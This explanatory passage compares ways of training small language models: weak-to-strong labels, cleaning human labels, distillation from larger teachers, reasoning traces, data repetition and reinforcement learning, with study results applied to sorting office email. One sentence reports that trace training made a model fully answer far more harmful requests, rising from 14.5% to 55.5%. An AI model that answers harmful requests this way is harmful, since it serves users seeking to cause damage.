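Weak-to-strong training can also fail when the inputs change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the strong model often ended up worse than its weak supervisors when the data differed from what those supervisors had learned on. They address this by using several weak models and learning during training how much weight to give each one. An office would run a similar risk if it trained a labelling model on one branch's emails and then used it for another's.

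Human labels aren't necessarily cleaner than a model's, either. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, these models agreed with the human labels only 63% to 64% of the time. Yet larger models mostly learned better from the small models' labels than from the human ones, as long as training gave more weight to the labels the small model was confident about.

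In Afzali and colleagues' study, the benefit of better labels shrank as the Qwen students grew, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 points at 14 billion. The OPT models showed no such pattern, so it's unclear whether better labels generally help smaller models more. The researchers ran each experiment once and used another model to do the scoring. That model compared each student with an earlier version of the same student, so we can't tell from the scores whether a small student beat a large one.

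### Checking labels or collecting more

Most human-labelled datasets are far more accurate than GPT-2's labels, so cleaning them helps less. *Clean or Annotate* compared ways to use a budget of 12,000 annotations. One was to label 12,000 examples once each. Another was to label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority vote, which gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. For comparison, the study also trained models on 12,000 gold labels, each combining all the annotations available for its example, which exceeded the budget.

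The purpose was to compare these methods within each model, but the published tables also allow comparisons across models. DistilRoBERTa has 82 million parameters and DeBERTa-XLarge has 750 million.

| Task | DistilRoBERTa, 12,000 gold labels | DeBERTa-XLarge, 4,000 majority votes | DeBERTa-XLarge, 12,000 single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 49.7 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
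| Sentiment | 57.3 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 7.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 |

The smaller model had the best labels in the study and three times as many examples as the larger model in the middle column, but it scored lower on every task, including by 13.9 points on sentiment. The last column is a better test of label quality because both models had 12,000 examples, and the gap was wider there.

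These models differ in more than size. DeBERTa has a newer architecture, and DistilRoBERTa is a distilled checkpoint. DistilRoBERTa scores so low on the second and fourth tasks that its training may have gone badly. The gaps for offensive language and sentiment are therefore probably more representative.

For each model, having more labels mattered more than checking every one. Both models scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher on every task when trained on the 12,000 single labels than on the 4,000 majority votes. Replacing the single labels with gold ones added at most about 2 points for either model, often less than the variation between training runs. Even with gold labels, DistilRoBERTa scored at least 4.2 points below DeBERTa with single labels on every task.

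Checking a few well-chosen labels made better use of the money. The most consistent method worked like this:

1. Label 10,000 examples once and train a model on them.
2. Find the 1,000 examples on which the model's loss is highest, meaning that it gives the least probability to their labels.
3. Spend the remaining 2,000 annotations on labelling each of these twice more, and take the majority vote.
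4. Continue training the model on the corrected set.

On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels this method picked out were wrong. Averaged across the models, the method scored higher than using 12,000 single labels on all four tasks, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen labels instead gave a worse DistilRoBERTa than spending the whole budget on single labels. The study found no clear sign that cleaning helped small models more than large ones, so an office would have the same reason to clean its labels whichever model it chose.

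### When good data need a good enough model

All these experiments assume that the small model can learn the task from clean labels. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, studied a harder problem, whether fine-tuning can teach a model a new fact well enough for it to work out the consequences. They invented 75 news items and wrote five questions about each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and one of its questions asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

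Training only on questions and answers about a news item worked much better than training on the item itself, which worked poorly. A model wrote many questions about the item and answered them with the item in view. Park and colleagues did this with six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained every size on the data written by every other size, which separates the effect of the data's quality from that of the learning model's ability.

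Success required both a good enough model and good enough data, and exceeding the minimum on one did not make up for falling short on the other. On a chart of model size against the size of the model that wrote the data, the successful combinations formed a rectangle. If better data could steadily make up for a smaller model, the rectangle would instead have had a sloping edge, because each step down in model size would require somewhat better data to reach the same score.

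The chart covers only the 150 mathematics and coding questions, so the edges of the rectangle are approximate. The smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled with the questions even when the news item was in the prompt. If a model can't use a fact in its prompt, cleaner training examples about that fact are unlikely to help.

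## When a larger model writes the training data

An office that settles on a small model can pay people to label more emails, or pay to train a large model and have it label them. Kang, Xu and Ritter (2023) compared both options in *Distill or Annotate?* to find the best version of T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters, that a fixed budget could buy.

### What human labels and a teacher cost

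The first option spends all the money on human labels and trains T5-Small on them directly. The other option is distillation:

1. Buy a first batch of human labels and fine-tune T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, on it.
2. Run T5-XXL over unlabelled texts and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
3. Train T5-Small to reproduce those probabilities.

A student model learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from a bare label. If the teacher gives an email a 60% chance of being "billing" and a 35% chance of being "delivery", the student also learns that the two categories are easy to confuse.

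Human labels cost from 13 cents for checking a fact to 37 cents for writing a paraphrase. Computing time cost $1.875 an hour for each graphics processor. Kang and colleagues counted the pretrained models as free because anyone can download them.

Distillation beat extra human labelling by a wide margin on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims that the models had to judge from memory. With 1,000 labels, T5-Small scored 49.7%. Spending another $150 on 1,162 more labels raised its score only to 49.8%, while spending the same amount on the teacher and 182,000 unlabelled claims raised it to 71.7%. This comparison overstates the advantage of distillation, because T5-Small had barely begun to learn the task from 1,000 labels. With 5,000 labels, it scored 67.2%, and an extra $150 raised that to 68.9% with human labels or 74.8% with distillation.

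The student's improvement depended on the larger teacher, not just on more text. When a second T5-Small acted as teacher on 100,000 unlabelled claims, the student reached only 67.6%, compared with 74.2% with T5-XXL as teacher.

With far more money, human labels did better. The table compares T5-XXL, fine-tuned on a small share of the labels, with T5-Small trained in both ways. (The teacher had 5,000 labels on the first three tasks and 10,000 on the last two.)

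| Task | T5-XXL, few labels | T5-Small, distilled | T5-Small, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.5 (92,217 labels) |
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 78.0 | 74.2 | 76.9 (104,966) |
| Recognising named entities | 74.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 (11,966) |
| Writing paraphrases | 74.8 | 73.8 | 69.3 (49,673) |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 26.1 | 17.8 | 26.2 (87,372) |

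T5-Small beat a model about 180 times its size by 3 points at recognising paraphrases. This is a win under comparison (b), but the small model's labels cost $18,443, while the teacher's 5,000 labels cost $1,000 and the published budgets imply that fine-tuning it cost only about $35 more. T5-Small also matched the larger model on Natural Questions, though Lewis and colleagues found that many answers in that test also appear in the training data. On the other three tasks, T5-Small did not catch up even with all the available labels.

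Distilling a small model from a larger teacher costs much less than buying enough additional labels to reach the same score. On recognising paraphrases, it took $1,980 of additional labels to match what distillation achieved for $161. On named entities, it took $1,300 of labels to match $502 of distillation. On writing paraphrases, even $14,469 of additional labels fell short of a distilled model that cost $245. But the distilled T5-Small did not overtake its teacher on any task.

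Human labels were sometimes the better choice when the budget was small. Starting with 5,000 entity labels, T5-Small scored 68.2 after another $100 was spent on labels, but 65.3 if the $100 was spent on distillation. Distillation did worse because fine-tuning the teacher used up most of the money.

Kang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as a labeller, at about 5 cents per entity label instead of 26 cents. For the same $200, its labels produced a worse student than the fine-tuned T5-XXL did, although GPT-3.5 was much larger. Current models would write better labels, so this result is more useful as evidence for fine-tuning the teacher than as a guide to today's prices.

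### When a better teacher makes a worse student

It seems obvious that a better teacher should produce a better student, but this holds only up to a point. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of ordinary text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities. The law they fitted has the form

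L_S = L_T + G · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The second term is the distance between student and teacher, which shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The factor G depends on how good the teacher is:

G = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text, and c₀, c, d and f are fitted constants. As the teacher's loss falls, G rises. A better teacher therefore sets a better target but leaves the student further away from it. These invented numbers show how the two effects can combine:

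| Teacher's loss | Distance to the teacher | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 2.4 | 0.12 | 2.52 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The best teacher in the table produces only the second-best student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that as teachers improved, students matched their probabilities less closely, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of a better teacher. Teachers of different sizes but equal loss produced equally good students, so size had no effect of its own.

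In the same experiments, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation when there was enough text, and larger students needed more text to reach that point. Kang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since on four of the five tasks above, T5-Small did better with all the human labels than with distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues advise against training a teacher for a single student, while Kang and colleagues found it cheaper than human labelling, even after paying to fine-tune the teacher. The two studies seem to disagree because Busbridge and colleagues had to pretrain their teachers from scratch and could train students on web text instead. An office starts with a pretrained teacher, and its alternative is human labels at 13 cents or more each.

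Like the additive law, this one predicts pretraining loss, not accuracy at a task such as sorting email. It also always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, although the student did better than its teacher in some of the experiments.

### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

Teacher models now often supply both an answer and a reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes before it answers. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, far longer than the brief explanations used in Distilling Step-by-Step.

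Long traces suit large students better than small students. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long solutions in which it checked and revised its work, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. They also compared training on solutions from a teacher with 3 billion parameters and training on solutions from one with 72 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

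| Student's parameters | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. The pattern was similar but weaker for the choice of teacher. Some of these differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points.

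The larger student scored higher in every column, as expected under comparison (c). A smaller student outscored the next size up only when the larger one had poorly chosen data. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 when trained on short traces, just above the 42.3 of the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the small teacher. A mixture of one part long traces to four parts short ones raised the smaller model's score to 45.9, still 3 points below the larger model's best.

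The Llama students are an exception. When both were trained on the same short traces, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 33.1 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 31.5. When both were trained on the large teacher's solutions, the smaller model scored 32.8 and the larger one 25.6. The larger model was ahead only when they were trained on long traces. The smaller model comes from a later release, so better pretraining may explain its lead.

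Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models lack the knowledge to follow long solutions. Training on long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics less than it hurt the general model of the same size. They also found that the training mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but". Similarly, models in the 2023 imitation study picked up ChatGPT's style more readily than its accuracy.

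*MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested compromises between the two kinds of teacher by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary one in different proportions. The blended teachers wrote traces of intermediate length, and two 3-billion-parameter students usually learned most from one of these blends.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, August 2026) looks at how familiar a solution is to the student, instead of how long it is. The researchers had two large models solve each training problem. They built one dataset from the solutions to which the student already gave the higher probability, and another from the rest. They then counted on how many of ten tests each dataset led to the better score. Some rows add up to less than ten because of ties.

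| Student's parameters | One pass: familiar won / unfamiliar won | Five passes: familiar won / unfamiliar won |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| 3 billion | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 4 billion | 10 / 0 | 6 / 3 |
| 7 billion | 8 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
| 8 billion | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 |

Familiar solutions worked best for all the student models at first. With longer training, the two largest gained more from unfamiliar ones, while the smallest tended to start repeating themselves. Size may not be the only cause, because the students came from different generations of Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter one specialised in mathematics. Each score is also the best from up to 20 saved versions of a model, so some of the closer results could be due to chance.

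An office with a small model should therefore not assume that the longest explanations from the strongest available model are the best training data. It can try short ones first, which also cost less to generate.

### How far more traces can take a small model

A small model that struggles with a few thousand long traces may still learn a great deal from a million. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples, to find out what makes a good set of traces. They used the results to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on it.

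The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 on 12 tests. R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 traces from its R1 model, averaged 42.9. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so OpenThinker3-7B's lead comes from its data and from starting with a different version of Qwen2.5.

The lead is probably slightly overstated. R1-Distill-7B's average includes a score of 33.2 on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, but the model scored 48.8 in another experiment in the same paper. With the higher score, its average would be 44.2. In a separate evaluation, R1-Distill-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the OpenThoughts data each scored higher than the other on two of four tests.

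The choice of questions strongly affected scores. Among the programming datasets, the best source of questions gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Using the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, while spreading the same number of examples over 16 sources gave 36.4.

DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B across the tests, but students trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored about 2 points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. This looks like the capacity gap, though the two teachers were close enough in ability that differences in their writing style could also explain the result. Weaker teachers are not better in general, since traces from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus produced much worse students than traces from either of the other two.

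Removing traces with wrong answers brought no clear benefit, which is odd given how much harm wrong labels did in the weak-to-strong experiments. This is possibly because a long trace contains many useful steps even if the last one fails. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds that students trained only on traces with wrong answers did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and suggests that the wrong answers come from harder and more instructive problems.

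The training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, an effect the reasoning scores don't measure. In a safety test, the share of harmful requests it fully answered rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

Small models can keep improving as training data grows over a wide range of sizes. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained students on between 1,000 and 500,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, covering many subjects. They found no general plateau, contrary to earlier claims that about 1,000 well-chosen traces are enough. The table shows their results for two sizes of Llama trained on randomly chosen traces.

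| Test | 8B, 1,000 traces | 8B, 100,000 | 8B, 500,000 | 70B, 1,000 | 70B, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.1 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.6 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27.3 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 50.6 |

At 500,000 traces, the 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on three of the tests but had stopped improving on SuperGPQA. The gain from adding traces also depended on how the team selected them. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 traces brought almost no improvement when the team chose problems on which two large models disagreed, but it raised all four scores when they chose traces that used a variety of reasoning strategies.

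When the number of traces rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the smaller model gained more points than the larger one on three of the four tests, but it remained far behind. The 70-billion-parameter model with 1,000 traces beat the 8-billion-parameter model with 500,000 on every test, so the smaller model did not win under (b) even with 500 times as much data.

### Students that beat a larger model

Some small students beat a larger distilled model. An earlier OpenThinker with 32 billion parameters, trained on 114,000 traces, averaged 64.5 on eight of the tests. OpenThinker3-7B, with less than a quarter of the parameters but ten times as many training examples, averaged 63.3 on the same eight. It slightly outscored another version of the 32-billion-parameter model (62.1), which was trained on the same kind of traces with unchecked answers.

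This is a narrow win under (b), and the smaller model also had a better data recipe. When both sizes were trained on the 114,000 checked traces, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9, more than 22 points below the larger one.

On a single subject, training data can make up for a larger difference in size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on all 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples scored 91.2 on MATH-500, against 88.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the table above. About 70% of the OpenThoughts examples are mathematics problems. On the three broader tests, the smaller model trailed the Llama by 17 to 21 points, which is consistent with the view that the task determines whether a smaller model can win.

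Student models rarely beat their own teachers. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, averaged 64.2. The student scored higher on only one test, a set of engineering entrance exams, where it got 72.4 and the teacher got 69.9.

Guha and colleagues report a much clearer case in law. The task was to decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion leaned conservative, liberal or neither. They had DeepSeek-R1 classify 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the reasoning traces whose answer matched the majority, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them.

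| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, traces checked by majority vote | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, traces checked against expert labels | 82.8% |

The student beat its teacher by 8 points without any human labels, probably because the majority vote removed many of R1's inconsistent mistakes, so the student learned from better answers than R1 gives on a single attempt. Checking against expert labels added less than a point. These are wins under (a), because R1 had no training on the task. An office could use the same method by having a large model sort each email several times and keeping a label only when most of the attempts agree.

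### Repeating examples or adding new ones

An office with some good traces can generate more or train longer on those it has. The advantage of repetition described earlier also held in a more extreme comparison. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for 128 passes on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, than one trained for a single pass on 51,200.

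The best number of passes depended on the model. All runs below used the same number of training updates, and the scores are averages over two mathematics competitions and GPQA.

| Passes × examples | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 29.1 | 33.4 | 36.5 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 25.7 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| 128 × 400 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 38.4 |

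The smallest model peaked after 8 passes and then lost more than half of its score, while Olmo 3 hardly changed between 16 and 128 passes. The larger Qwen3 model beat the smaller one in every row. But the smaller model with 8 passes scored almost twice as high as the larger one with a single pass, so comparing sizes can easily mislead if one model has not trained for long enough.

Repetition helps partly because models learn to finish their answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. After one pass, Olmo 3 finished its answer before running out of space only 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

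*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends stopping training when the model can predict nearly every token of its training examples. This was slightly too late for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose score was highest when it predicted 96.1% of the tokens correctly and had fallen by the time it predicted 99.9%.

New examples still helped when the number of updates was allowed to grow, but only if the teacher was good enough. The comparison above holds the number of updates fixed, so every new example replaces a repetition. When the number of passes was instead fixed at 16, quadrupling the data from 400 to 1,600 examples raised Olmo 3's average from 26.1 to 35.5 with traces written by an 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 with traces written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

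This also explains why the larger trace datasets worked. Guha and colleagues made five passes through their 1.2 million examples, and Li, Emad and colleagues made eight through their 500,000, so both teams used many different examples and also repeated them. An office with a limited budget can try extra passes first, since they are cheaper than new data, as long as it tests the model on emails the model has not seen and stops training when the score falls.

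### Reinforcement learning after imitation

A student model that copies its teacher's traces depends on what the teacher can write. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for its own correct solutions. A program can check these solutions, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code.

Because the reward comes from the check, the model can in principle go beyond what a teacher showed it, but only if it sometimes succeeds by itself. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of finding a solution to learn from. If imitation first raises its success rate to 20%, the chance is 97%.

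This is one reason developers usually start with imitation. Li, Emad and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small model learns more from a strong teacher's traces than from reinforcement learning alone. They suggest that traces introduce new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning can then explore.

The OpenThoughts evaluation includes two models, AceReason and Skywork, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-7B after it had learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 traces.

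| Model | Average of 12 tests | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | CodeElo (programming) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 42.9 | 51.3 | 19.9 | 12.4 |
| AceReason, 57,000 problems | 52.9 | 71.0 | 32.9 | 10.9 |
| Skywork, 119,000 problems | 51.6 | 68.3 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B, imitation only | 55.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 | 10.2 |

Reinforcement learning added about 9 or 10 points to the average, or 7 to 9 using the higher GPQA score for R1-Distill-7B. It used far fewer problems than the original imitation training, though the model had to write many solutions to each. The gains were large in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but there were none on expert questions that depend more on knowledge.

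OpenThinker3-7B reached a slightly higher average without reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore teach a model of this size more than R1-Distill-7B had learned, and better traces might have helped R1-Distill-7B as much as reinforcement learning did. The two methods also work together, as they did in training VibeThinker-3B.

Reinforcement learning would save little labelling when sorting email, because a program can't check whether "billing" is the right category unless someone has already labelled the email.
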